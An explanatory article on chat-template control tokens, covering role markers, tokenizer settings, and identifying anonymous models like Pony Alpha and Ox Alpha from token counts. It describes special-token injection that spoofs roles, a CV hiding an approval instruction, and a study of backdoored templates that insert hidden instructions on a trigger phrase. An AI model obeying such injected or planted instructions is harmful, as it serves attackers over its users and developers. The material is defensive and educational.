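# Chat-template control tokens: identifying models, overriding system prompts, and filtering

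## How a chat message becomes tokens

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model further trained to hold a conversation. The user sees an exchange of messages, which the model receives as a single sequence of numbers. Each number stands for a token, usually a short piece of text, and the model only computes which token is likely to come next. A few tokens, called control tokens or special tokens, mark where each message begins and ends and whether the developer, the user or the model wrote it, rather than representing ordinary text.

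Control tokens differ between model families, so they can reveal which model an anonymous service uses. They are also a security problem because anyone can type the characters that spell a control token, and some software converts those characters into the token itself. The model may then treat a user's text as the developer's. Many providers and makers of the software that runs models now reject or re-encode such text.

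### Tokens and the vocabulary

A program called the tokenizer turns text into tokens. It uses a fixed list, the vocabulary, in which each entry pairs a piece of text with a number, its id. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of up to 32,064 entries, according to Microsoft's documentation page, *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*.

A list of that length cannot hold every English word, let alone every surname, typing error and line of code, so tokenizers also store parts of words, called subwords. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, by the security company HiddenLayer, explains that the vocabulary comes from counting which sequences of characters appear most often in a sample of text. Common words get their own entries, and rarer ones are split into several pieces. When HiddenLayer ran a sample sentence through one of OpenAI's tokenizers, most words took one token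 each, but "tokenization" took more than one. Because some pieces are very short, the tokenizer can spell out almost any string, even one that has no entry of its own.

The model uses each id to look up one vector, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. Its computation starts from these vectors, and it never receives the letters themselves.

Control tokens are extra entries in the same vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content. Some have nothing to do with chat. One marks the start of a text, another marks the end and stops the generation, and a third pads short inputs to a uniform length. The source code of torchtune, a PyTorch library for adapting models, lists eleven special tokens for Phi-3, with ids from 32000 to 32010. One ends a text, one ends a turn, three announce a speaker, and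 the remaining six are placeholders with no function until a developer trains the model to use them. Each control token has a reserved id, which no ordinary piece of text shares.

Role markers are the tokens that identify the speaker. The common roles are "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model, and "system" for directions on how the model should behave. The system message, or system prompt, holds the developer's instructions, such as what the product is for and what it should refuse. It comes before the conversation, and developers mean it to outrank whatever the user types. Models that can search the web or run programs often have another role for the results of those tools. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a scheme in which a role indicates who is speaking, how the model should read the text, and how much authority the text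 has. Tool output has the least authority in this scheme, so the model should use it but never follow instructions in it.

### One request, from message to reply

In a short request on Microsoft's page for Phi-3, the system message tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, and the user asks how to explain the internet to a medieval knight. At this stage the application holds a list of two entries, each with a role and some text.

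First, the chat template, a small program, turns the list into one string. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a general-purpose templating language with conditions and loops (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). For this request, the template writes the system marker, the system message, an end-of-turn marker, the user marker, the question, another end-of-turn marker and finally the assistant marker, with nothing after it.

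In the second step, the tokenizer reads that string from left to right, replacing the spelling of each control token with its reserved id and splitting everything else into subwords. *Phi3TokenizerHelper.cs*, a file in Microsoft's machine-learning code for .NET, gives the ids as 32006 for the system marker, 32010 for the user marker, 32001 for the assistant marker and 32007 for the end of a turn. A request with one system message and one question therefore always becomes 32006, the ids of the system message, 32007, 32010, the ids of the question, 32007, 32001.

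The third step belongs to the model. Given the ids $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary,

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

and the software around it picks one entry, adds it to the end of the row and runs the model again. Since the last id in the row is 32001, the likely continuations are openings of an answer. In sample output that Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers library, prints for Phi-3, prompt and reply form one unbroken string, with the reply's first word, "Certainly!", directly after the assistant marker. The answer is over when the model produces an end-of-turn token. The software then stops, removes the control tokens and shows the user the text.

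Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, warns that without the final assistant marker, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. The model continues whatever text it is given, so if the text stops in the middle of a question, more of the question is a reasonable continuation.

A second question goes through the same steps. The template renders the whole conversation again, including the model's earlier reply with an assistant marker in front of it. In another of Microsoft's examples, the user asks what to see in Paris, gets a numbered list of sights, and then asks what is so great about number one. The new prompt has to include the list because "number one" would otherwise refer to nothing.

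### How the markers get their meaning

A new control token has no meaning to a model before training. Fogel and colleagues make the general point that language models process sequences of tokens and have no native understanding of roles. That understanding comes from training in two stages. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, where it learns to continue documents of all kinds. They then train it further on conversations that a template has already rendered, markers included. In thousands of examples, the text after a system marker gives instructions and the text after the assistant marker follows them, so the model learns to predict that pattern. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the vector of the turn-opening marker is the one the model receives at every genuine turn boundary in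 this second stage.

Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models descended from the same base model, but their developers trained them with different markers. According to Hugging Face's guide, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong set. This suggests that the base model did not already have a notion of what a user is.

Phi-3 shows the same thing over time. Microsoft revised the model in June 2024 with additional training data, and its release notes list explicit support for the system marker. Torchtune has a setting that drops system messages before they reach Phi-3, and PyTorch's documentation shows it on by default, presumably a leftover from the first release. So a developer can write a system prompt that the model never receives, or that it receives behind a marker its training barely covered. A system prompt has authority only because a template put it in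 the expected place and earlier training made the model inclined to follow text there.

### One string, two encodings

The second of the three steps has a weakness. Before the tokenizer runs, the template joins its own markers and everyone's messages into one string, with no record of who supplied which characters. If the user's question contains the characters that spell the assistant marker, the tokenizer matches them just as it would match the template's own marker.

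A tokenizer can encode typed text that matches a control token in two ways. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), shows both for Phi-3's `<|assistant|>` marker. With the tokenizer's ordinary settings, the typed marker becomes the single id 32001, the same id as the template's own marker. With the `split_special_tokens` option on, it becomes six ordinary ids: 529, 29989 (the vertical bar), 465 and 22137 (which together spell "assistant"), 29989 again, and 29958.

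Both versions decode to the same text, but the model receives different input. It gets either the single vector that began every assistant turn in its training or six vectors that it learned from ordinary prose and code, where angle brackets and vertical bars occur for many reasons. Zhan and colleagues describe the same pair of encodings for Qwen3, where the turn-opening marker is either one reserved id or six subwords. They also note that the request, the served text and the log show the same string in both cases. An auditor can therefore distinguish the two only by their ids, which few people log.

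Most software takes the first route by default. The option in Hugging Face's tokenizers is off unless someone turns it on, and the library's documentation page *Tokenizer* lists keeping special tokens in one piece among a tokenizer's functions. A test in the .NET code, *Phi3Tests.cs*, gives the tokenizer the end-of-turn marker as typed text and passes only if the tokenizer returns the single id 32007. This behavior is sensible when the text comes from a template but bad when it comes from an untrusted source, and the tokenizer treats both the same way.

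### Instructions and data in one stream

Willison's note relays an August 2024 post of the same title by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Using the Hugging Face tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 with its default settings, Karpathy encoded a string that contained the spelling of the end-of-text token. The tokenizer inserted the real token, id 128001, in the middle of what could have been a user's message. He compared this to SQL injection.

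Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed as a name directly into an SQL command. If the visitor types a name followed by the right punctuation and a second command, the database runs the second command too. It treats part of the visitor's text as an instruction instead of data because the website joined that text to its own command before the database parsed them.

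The comparison with a database parser fits the tokenizer almost exactly. Both apply fixed rules to trusted and untrusted text that has already been joined together. A careful website uses a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Karpathy similarly advised encoding text with special-token recognition switched off and having the program add the real special tokens itself. Both he and Willison thought the standard template function might already do this, though Willison asked for confirmation. But two years later, Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM, a common program for serving models, passes a marker typed into a tool result to the model as the reserved id.

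The analogy with SQL breaks down once the token ids reach the model. SQL's grammar guarantees that a closing quotation mark in the right place ends a piece of text, whereas a model has only a tendency, learned from examples, to treat a marker as a boundary. The model may therefore give too little weight to a genuine system message, or follow an instruction in text that contains no control tokens.

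The second failure is a type of what security researchers call prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, a user writes text that makes the model follow instructions the user has no right to give. In an indirect prompt injection, such text arrives inside material the model reads for someone else, such as a web page, an email or tool output.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people to expect a complete fix, as parameterised queries were for SQL injection. He wrote that a model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. That overstates the case a little for chat models, because the second stage of training is meant to make them treat their sources differently,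 and it partly works. But nothing enforces the difference, and his doubt that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection follows from that.

David C and Karpathy disagree less than the two titles suggest, since Karpathy was writing about how special tokens are parsed and David C about any text that might sway a model. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Karpathy's remedy would not stop this, because the line is plain English and contains no special tokens.

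## How to read a model's chat template and control tokens

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, along with the files that define its message format. An operator can use these files to list every control token, its reserved ID, and the exact text the template puts around each message. The list helps find formatting errors and identify which model an anonymous service runs.

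### The files and what to note in them

The first step is to find the template. *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes two places for it, either a separate file called chat_template.jinja or chat_template.json, or a field inside tokenizer_config.json. AWS strongly recommends that developers use only one, so it helps to check whether a model has both. The field in tokenizer_config.json can also hold several named templates, such as a default and another for tool use, and the first one listed may not be the one that runs. People who run models on their own machines often download them in GGUF, a format that packs the parameters, tokenizer and template into one file. In that case, the template to read is the one inside the GGUF file.

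The next step is to read the added tokens, which tokenizer_config.json usually lists. Each entry has an id, the characters that spell the token, and a few yes-or-no settings. For example, id 151655 in one of Alibaba's Qwen vision models is a placeholder for an image.

The next step is to sort the tokens by function. Meta's prompt-format page for *Llama 3.1* lists one token that starts the prompt, one that ends a text (only base models generate it) and one for padding. Two header tokens enclose the name of each role. Of the other three, the end-of-turn token means that the model has finished responding to the user, the end-of-message token means that it has paused for a tool's result, and the last introduces a tool call. Meta's *Llama 4* adds six tokens for images, including one that represents part of a picture and two that separate the tiles the software cuts it into. Many vocabularies also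 contain spare tokens. Qwen's note on its first 7B model reports 205 that developers can use as they like.

The template is a more reliable guide to what each token does than the field names are. According to Qwen's *核心概念* ("Key Concepts"), Qwen models have neither a start-of-text token nor an end-of-sequence token. But most software uses the end-of-sequence field to determine when to stop, so Qwen's developers put the end-of-turn token there.

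Each entry has a setting called "special", which determines how other software handles the token. An added token keeps its single reserved id whether or not the developer declares it special, but two options act only on tokens declared special. One removes them from the model's output before the user sees it, and the other, `split_special_tokens`, breaks typed markers into subwords. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, `split_special_tokens` leaves tool-protocol tokens whole because the developer never declared them special, and a filter can miss the same tokens for the same reason.

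Developers probably leave these tokens undeclared because other software has to find them in the model's output. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a guide to serving an open model from Meta, describes a program that uses control tokens to separate the model's reasoning from its answer. If the server strips those tokens first, the user receives the reasoning and answer run together.

The last step is to render a short test conversation, once as text and once as token ids, with the same settings as the live service, because templates have switches that change the prompt. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* points out that turning thinking off in Qwen3 makes the template insert an empty reasoning block before the reply. The template of QwQ, an earlier Qwen model, opens a reasoning block in every reply.

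### The main families

Most developers write a control token as a name between angle brackets and vertical bars. Llama 2 and Mistral use square brackets for user-message markers, and Gemma 3 uses angle brackets alone. Gemma 4 adds a single bar, on the left in the opening token and on the right in the closing one.

| Model | What opens a turn (names without punctuation) | What ends it | Other features |
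|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | im_start, then the role | im_end | No start-of-text token; tool results sit inside a user turn |
| gpt-oss | start, then the role, then message | end; return or call when generation stops | Each reply names a channel |
| Llama 2 | INST, before a user message | closing INST; closing s after the reply | System text sits inside the first user message |
| Llama 3.1 | start_header_id, the role, end_header_id | eot_id, or eom_id while waiting for a tool | Tool results have the role "ipython" |
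| Llama 4 | header_start, the role, header_end | eot | Image tokens |
| Muse Glimmer | start, then role and recipient, then message | eom, or eot after the final answer | The recipient is the model itself, a tool or the user |
| Mistral, tokenizer V3 | INST, before a user message | closing INST; closing s after the reply | A separate token introduces the list of tools |
| Gemma 3 | start_of_turn, then the role | end_of_turn | The role for replies is "model"; no system role |
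| Gemma 4 | turn, then the role | turn, in its closing form | System role; image and audio tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | User or Assistant | end of sentence, after replies only | System text has no marker of its own |
| GLM-4.5 | system, user, assistant or observation | no separate token | The observation marker introduces tool results |
| Kimi K2 | im_system, im_user or im_assistant, then the role, then im_middle | im_end | Names the role twice, as a token and as a word |
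| Seed-OSS | seed:bos, then the role | seed:eos | Uses "beginning" and "end of sequence" names for turns |

The entries for Llama 2, gpt-oss and Gemma come from the developers' pages: Meta's page on Llama 2, OpenAI's guide to its harmony format, and Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* (for older Gemma models) and *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* (for newer ones). Readers can check the last four rows against the template file that ships with each model.

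Formats change between versions, so a family name alone doesn't identify the format. Qwen, for instance, had reached version 3.8 by November 2026. Developers also correct templates after release, so the file a service loads takes precedence over any published table.

### One conversation in four formats

Suppose the developer's system message is "You are a helpful assistant" and the user asks for the capital of France. Four templates wrap these two texts as follows.

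| Position | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 | gpt-oss | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system text | turn start, "system", line break | text start, header start, "system", header end, blank line | a complete system message from OpenAI's format, then message start, "developer", content start, a heading | text start, user-message start, system-text start, line break |
| Between the two texts | turn end, line break, turn start, "user", line break | turn end, header start, "user", header end, blank line | message end, message start, "user", content start | line break, system-text end, blank line |
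| After the question | turn end, line break, turn start, "assistant", line break | turn end, header start, "assistant", header end, blank line | message end, message start, "assistant" | user-message end |

Qwen3 needs five control tokens for this, Llama 3.1 needs nine, and gpt-oss needs ten. In all three, the role is a word after a general-purpose marker. In Qwen3, system and user turns therefore start with the same reserved token ID, and only the next word distinguishes them. Phi-3 instead has a separate token for each role.

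Llama 2's chat template has no system turn. It puts the system text inside the user's message, where only the surrounding tags separate the developer's words from the user's.

The gpt-oss format has two roles above the user, "system" and "developer". The system message contains the model's identity, the dates, the amount of reasoning and the available channels. The developer message contains what other developers call the system prompt. OpenAI ranks the roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. An auditor who puts a customer's instructions in the system message therefore gives them a higher rank than the format intends. The prompt stops before the header of the reply is complete. The model writes the rest of the header, starting with the channel: "analysis" for its reasoning, "commentary" for most tool calls or "final" for the answer.

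### From ChatML to harmony

OpenAI introduced the first widely copied format on 1 March 2023, when it opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, developers would send a list of messages, which the model would receive as tokens in a new format called Chat Markup Language, or ChatML. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* adds that OpenAI had trained the model on special tokens that separate the parts of the prompt.

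OpenAI described the format in a file it later withdrew, but edwardzjl (2023) preserves a copy in *openai's chat markup language*. The file gives two ways to write a conversation. The first is a list that keeps control tokens and text as separate items, so typed text can't become a control token. The second is a single string, which OpenAI labelled unsafe and compared to SQL injection, well before Karpathy did. OpenAI also hoped that marking the source of each text would help to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. However, it acknowledged that examples in user messages influenced the models of the time much more than system messages did, because the models had been trained on only a few system messages.

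Alibaba's Qwen team adopted ChatML's tokens for its first chat model and still uses them in Qwen3. In an early note, the team wrote that the spelled forms of control tokens exist only for ease of reference and that, in theory, the tokens never occur in input text. This second assumption fails once the public can type the spelled forms.

Formats spread partly because the choice of marker is arbitrary. Google tells developers fine-tuning a base Gemma model that they can use any scheme, as long as they use the same one in training and when serving the model. Copying an existing scheme saves work because serving software already supports it. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a function that copies another model's template to a new model.

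Developers change a format when it no longer fits what the model does. Google didn't train Gemma 3 or earlier Gemma models with system instructions, but it added a system role and new tokens in Gemma 4. Meta added a role for tool results in Llama 3.1. For Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, Meta replaced Llama's headers with a layout close to harmony, in which each message from the model has a named recipient.

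The first tokenizer from Mistral AI, a French developer, encoded the markers around a user's message as ordinary text. Mistral's *Control Tokens* estimates that each marker took three tokens (a bracket, the word and another bracket). Mistral replaced them with control tokens to shorten the prompt, make the boundaries between pieces of text cleaner and, according to Mistral, make the models more robust against prompt injection. The security gain is plausible. With the old markers, a typed copy could produce the same ordinary ids as the genuine marker, and no tokenizer setting could separate them. Control tokens make the separation possible, but only if the software encodes typed markers as subwords.

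### What remains unpublished for closed models

With a closed model, the provider's server renders the template, and customers see only roles and messages. In its ChatML file, OpenAI had told developers to expect direct access to the format, but it instead removed the file from its Python repository. On the company's forum, hanchung.lee asked when an update would appear, and Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that there were no current plans to publish one. OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), which describes how its models should behave, explains the roles and their order of authority but expressly leaves out the token format.

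OpenAI had to document a format again for gpt-oss, because people who run the model themselves have to produce the prompt. The harmony format is designed to resemble OpenAI's public interface in how it structures messages, which is only weak evidence that the closed models use the same token ids. A buyer of a closed model can ask the provider how it encodes typed control tokens, but can't check the answer in a configuration file.

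### Formatting errors and their symptoms

The most general error is using a template that differs from the one used in training. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* advises developers to reproduce that model's format exactly. Even spaces matter. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* shows that the first version of the company's template put a space before each user marker, which the second and third dropped. A space can change how the tokenizer divides the text after it, so a prompt that looks right may contain tokens that rarely appeared in that position during training. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* describes early disputes among users over which template was correct and refers them to the company's own encoding library as the authority.

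The symptoms vary. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns of problems that build up as the model generates, and at the very least of worse tool calls. A fault in the Gemma 4 template had a more visible effect. In *Fix*, ilayt reported that the template left out the header for the model's turn directly after a tool had run. Without the header, the model did not produce the tokens that mark its reasoning, so the serving software failed to find where the reasoning ended, and the raw reasoning leaked into the output.

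Poor answers alone don't prove that the template is at fault. In *prompt template*, a user who had trained Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 for translation got much worse results from Gemma 4 and suspected its template, but the training could equally be to blame. A more direct test is to render the same conversation with the template and with the developer's own library, then compare the token ids. Users have found discrepancies this way, as in *HF Tokenizer output does not match MistralTokenizer output*. For gpt-oss, *Errors in chat template compared to spec* compares the template in OpenAI's model repository with the published guide and reports differences, mostly involving tool calls.

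A doubled start token usually comes from rendering in two steps. The template writes the start-of-text token into a string, and the tokenizer, with its default settings, adds another when encoding it. irvingjr, in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, traced the fault to this sequence and noted that a common training tool uses the same setting. The text may look normal on screen, but the first two token ids are identical. Hugging Face warns that the extra token hurts performance and recommends rendering and encoding in one call, or turning off the tokenizer's additions when encoding separately. Qwen3 avoids this fault because it has no start-of-text token.

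If the serving software checks for the wrong stop token, the reply runs on after the model ends its turn, and the model may write the user's next message. Qwen's unusual entry in the end-of-sequence field is there to prevent this.

gpt-oss also uses different end tokens for generated and stored answers. The model finishes an answer with the return token, id 200002, but OpenAI instructs developers to replace it with the ordinary end token, id 200007, before storing the answer in the conversation history. They should also drop the reasoning that preceded a final answer, but keep any that led to a tool call still in progress. A service can handle the first question correctly and still get the second one wrong, so a test conversation needs at least two questions and, for an agent, a tool call.

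### The template as a program

Because a template is a program, someone who edits it can change the model's prompt without changing the model. Fogel and colleagues tested this with GGUF files. They edited the template to insert a hidden instruction before the developer's system prompt whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the user's latest message. Otherwise, the template produced the normal prompt. The edit added fewer than ten lines to templates that may have hundreds.

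The team tested eighteen models from seven families on four programs for running them. When the phrase appeared, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent. In a separate test, the models put web addresses chosen by the attacker into their answers more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality when the phrase was absent. They also tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, in 3,868 runs on two benchmarks. The altered templates redirected the agents' tool use and got past every defence in the benchmarks. Checks on incoming messages could not catch the instruction, because the template adds it after those checks.

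The researchers altered these files themselves, so the results show that the method works but don't measure how often anyone uses it. The opportunity is large, though, because Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, many of them made by volunteers rather than the original developers. The altered files passed the site's automated security scans. An earlier flaw in one program let templates run arbitrary code on the host computer, which developers can prevent by running templates in a sandbox. The hidden instruction works without such a flaw because it uses only ordinary features of the templating language.

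A test conversation won't reveal the change unless it contains the trigger phrase. Extracting the template from the file in use and comparing it line by line with the original developer's version is more reliable. Some differences will be legitimate repairs, like those to Gemma 4, but a formatting program shouldn't check a user's message for particular words and add instructions when it finds them.

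## How to identify a model from its tokens

Many customers use a model through another company's server, where they can't see the template or the tokenizer. But most of these services report how many tokens each request used, usually because they charge by the token. The count depends on the model's vocabulary, so anyone with access can send text and compare the reported count with the counts that published tokenizers produce for the same text.

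### Subtracting token counts

A single token count is of little use because it includes the template's control tokens and any system prompt the host adds, and the user doesn't know how long these are. In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, davedean (2026) gets around this by sending two requests and subtracting one count from the other. In the post's made-up example, "Hello" uses 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" uses 2,018. The control tokens and system prompt are the same both times, so the extra four tokens come from the added word. A tokenizer with its own entry for "elephant" would have added only one.

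Let $H$ be the number of hidden tokens, $T(x)$ the number that the tokenizer makes from a text $x$, and $N$ the count that the service reports. For a baseline text $b$ and a test string $s$,

$$N(b+s) - N(b) = [H + T(b+s)] - [H + T(b)] = T(b+s) - T(b).$$

$H$ cancels out of the difference. The tester then computes the same difference for each candidate with its published tokenizer, which runs on an ordinary computer, and looks for a candidate whose differences match on every string. Subtracting on both sides is safer than counting the test string alone, because a tokenizer sometimes merges the end of the baseline with the start of what follows. The calculation also assumes that $H$ stays fixed. A host that changes system prompts between requests would invalidate it, so a careful tester sends the baseline more than once.

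Tokenizers differ most on text their developers had to make choices about, such as long numbers, languages other than English, emoji and web addresses. Control tokens distinguish model families even more clearly. A typed control token counts as one token if it belongs to the model's own family and as several if it belongs to another. It counts as one only if the server lets typed text become a reserved id, so the same measurement can also test whether a filter works.

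### Pony Alpha

On 6 February 2026 OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models through one interface, listed a free model called Pony Alpha without naming its developer. Developers call this a stealth model. According to CGTN (2026), people guessed that it was a new GPT, a secret test of Claude or another surprise release from DeepSeek. davedean suspected it was GLM-5, which people expected that month from Z.ai, a Beijing company also called Zhipu. The test used seventeen strings and four published tokenizers. These eight strings were the most informative.

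| Test string | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM's opening pair, gMASK and sop | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| End-of-text marker (endoftext) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| ChatML start marker plus "system" | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek's start-of-text marker | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Fifteen digits in a row | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| A two-word Russian greeting | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
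| A short Chinese phrase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Three emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Pony Alpha used eleven tokens for DeepSeek's start marker, which a DeepSeek tokenizer encodes as one, and this ruled out DeepSeek. It used seven tokens for the ChatML start marker followed by "system", which Qwen encodes as two, so Qwen was ruled out as well. It used one token for the end-of-text marker that GLM and Qwen share, which ruled out Llama 3. GLM-4 was the only candidate left, and the only one that encoded GLM's opening pair as two tokens.

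GLM-4 matched sixteen of the seventeen strings, Qwen2.5 eleven, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 ten each. Six of the strings gave the same count under all four tokenizers, so they could not help tell the candidates apart. On the remaining eleven, GLM-4 matched ten, Qwen2.5 five, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 four each. A tester can avoid wasting requests by first running a long list of strings through the candidates' tokenizers, then sending only those whose counts differ.

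The only mismatch was the emoji string, which took seven tokens in Pony Alpha and nine in GLM-4. davedean guessed that the developer had slightly updated the tokenizer, and counted the mismatch as evidence for a newer GLM. The guess is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both matches and mismatches then support GLM. Z.ai has since published GLM-5's files, so anyone can check the guess by running the three emoji through its tokenizer.

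Elimination can rule out only the tokenizers on the list, and this list had none from OpenAI, Mistral or Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. The result for GLM's opening pair is stronger evidence than the eliminations, because an unrelated developer has little reason to put those two tokens in a vocabulary. But davedean could conclude from the counts only that the tokenizer was "very similar to GLM-4". Identifying the model as GLM-5 also relied on the expected release date and on users' praise for the model's answers.

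Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February. According to GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026), the company confirmed on Weibo that Pony was GLM-5.

### Ox Alpha

Z.ai did the same on a larger scale six months later. Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026, free and with no named developer, and soon had more than twice DeepSeek's usage there. CTGT, a research firm, measured its token counts on eleven probes, including Thai, Korean, Arabic, emoji and isolated East Asian characters. All eleven counts matched the GLM-5 vocabulary, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*.

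CTGT also had other evidence. The maximum temperature (the setting for how randomly the model chooses each token) was exactly 1.0, which fits Z.ai's documentation and rules out Google, OpenAI and xAI. Users could not turn off the model's reasoning. When a request contained an invalid role, Ox Alpha returned the same unusual error message as the GLM models on Z.ai's servers. The serving software produces that message, so it is evidence more about the host than about the model.

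Yisen Xi, an independent researcher in Beijing, used a version of the counting method that needs no published tokenizer. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, sent identical prompts to Ox Alpha and to known models, then subtracted each known model's count from Ox Alpha's. For a prompt $x$ and a candidate $c$, the difference is

$$\Delta(x) = (H_{\text{Ox}} - H_c) + (T_{\text{Ox}}(x) - T_c(x)).$$

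If the two models share a tokenizer, the second bracket is zero for every prompt, and $\Delta$ always equals the difference in hidden tokens. In the main run of twenty prompts, $\Delta$ was 75 against GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on every prompt that Xi could pair. This 75-token difference also fits CTGT's finding that Ox Alpha carried a hidden system prompt. Because both counts come from live services, the method can cover closed models, whose tokenizers are not public.

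Xi's most useful finding is that this can go wrong with short prompts, on which three unrelated models also kept a constant or nearly constant difference.

| Compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on three short prompts | Difference on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| step-3.7-flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| kimi-k3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

A short English question gives two tokenizers few chances to differ. A tester using only the three short prompts and allowing a spread of two tokens would have accepted five models as relatives of Ox Alpha, three of them wrongly. With the full set and no tolerance, the test kept the two GLM models and rejected all six unrelated models that Xi tried. Xi therefore requires at least one long Chinese text and one long English text. Eight models and one target are too few to show how often false matches happen, but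 three among six unrelated models are enough to justify using longer texts.

Token counts can also change when the same prompt is repeated. In a separate run of sixteen prompts, fifteen kept the difference of 75. For the sixteenth, Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens the first time, which fits that difference, but 20 the second, while the known models stayed at 30. Xi suggests the template, caching or faulty accounting as possible causes, and drops any prompt for which the target's count changes. Testers have to adopt that rule before they see which candidate matches best, or they could use it to discard unwelcome results.

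On Wednesday 26 August, Z.ai confirmed to Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was a new GLM model. NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*, citing the company's blog, adds that it was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash and that Z.ai had used the anonymous release to test the model and collect feedback. CTGT had published its result two days earlier. Xi dates the measurements that pointed to GLM-5.3 to 23 August, but concedes that a researcher's own dated logs are weak proof. In future, Xi recommends publishing a cryptographic digest of the conclusion beforehand, which publicly commits the researcher to the prediction without revealing it.

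### What a match proves

Two services that report the same token count for every text almost certainly use the same tokenizer. Developers tend to keep a tokenizer for years, so a match identifies a model family but rarely a version. Xi's test could not separate GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, and Ox Alpha turned out to be neither. It differs from GLM-5.2 in both size and design, although their vocabularies match. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a model with 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active at a time, compared with 744 billion and 40 billion in GLM-5.2. Most of its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, are also of a different type.

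Xi used the limits that OpenRouter lists for each model to narrow down the version. Of the 422 models in the catalogue, six had Ox Alpha's combination of context window (the most text a model can take in at once) and maximum reply length. However, these limits are service settings that a host can change. Ox Alpha had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, while the finished GLM-5.3-Flash has 1,310,720. Polaris Alpha, an earlier stealth model, went from 262,144 to about 400,000 when OpenAI released it as GPT-5.1. An auditor should therefore compare limits from the same date, which may require archived copies of the listings.

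The company that trained the tokenizer may not be the company that supplies the model, because developers who fine-tune an open-weight model normally keep its tokenizer. According to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, the legal software firm Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. Token counts for Tenet would presumably point to Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, although Harvey did the later training.

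A mismatch in token counts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can change its tokenizer. Willison (2026) believes that Claude Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model with a changed tokenizer. A tester who compared its token counts with those of Opus 4.6 would have found a difference and might have ruled out Anthropic as the developer. A tester who knows about such a change can use token counts to help determine whether a model came before or after it.

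The same newsletter shows how token evidence can mislead. It first lists matching token counts among the reasons to suspect Zhipu, then relays a claim that Ox Alpha used OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer, which moved speculation towards Microsoft. The newsletter gives no counts, so the cause of the mistake is uncertain, but there are two likely explanations.

Shared ancestry can make two tokenizers hard to tell apart. Zhipu built GLM-4's vocabulary partly from cl100k_base and added entries for Chinese and other languages, so both can give the same counts for English prose and common code. A tester who tried little else could easily have picked the wrong tokenizer. In davedean's table, too, the strings on which all four tokenizers agreed were mostly plain English, code and repeated characters.

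The other is the gateway, the intermediary that passes requests to the model. Xi warns that a gateway may transform the counts before it reports them. If it recounts all text with a single tokenizer, every model behind it will seem to use that tokenizer. A simple control is to send the same strings through the same gateway to a model whose tokenizer is public. If the reported counts don't match that tokenizer, the gateway's counts for the unknown model can't be relied on either.

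### Reflection 70B

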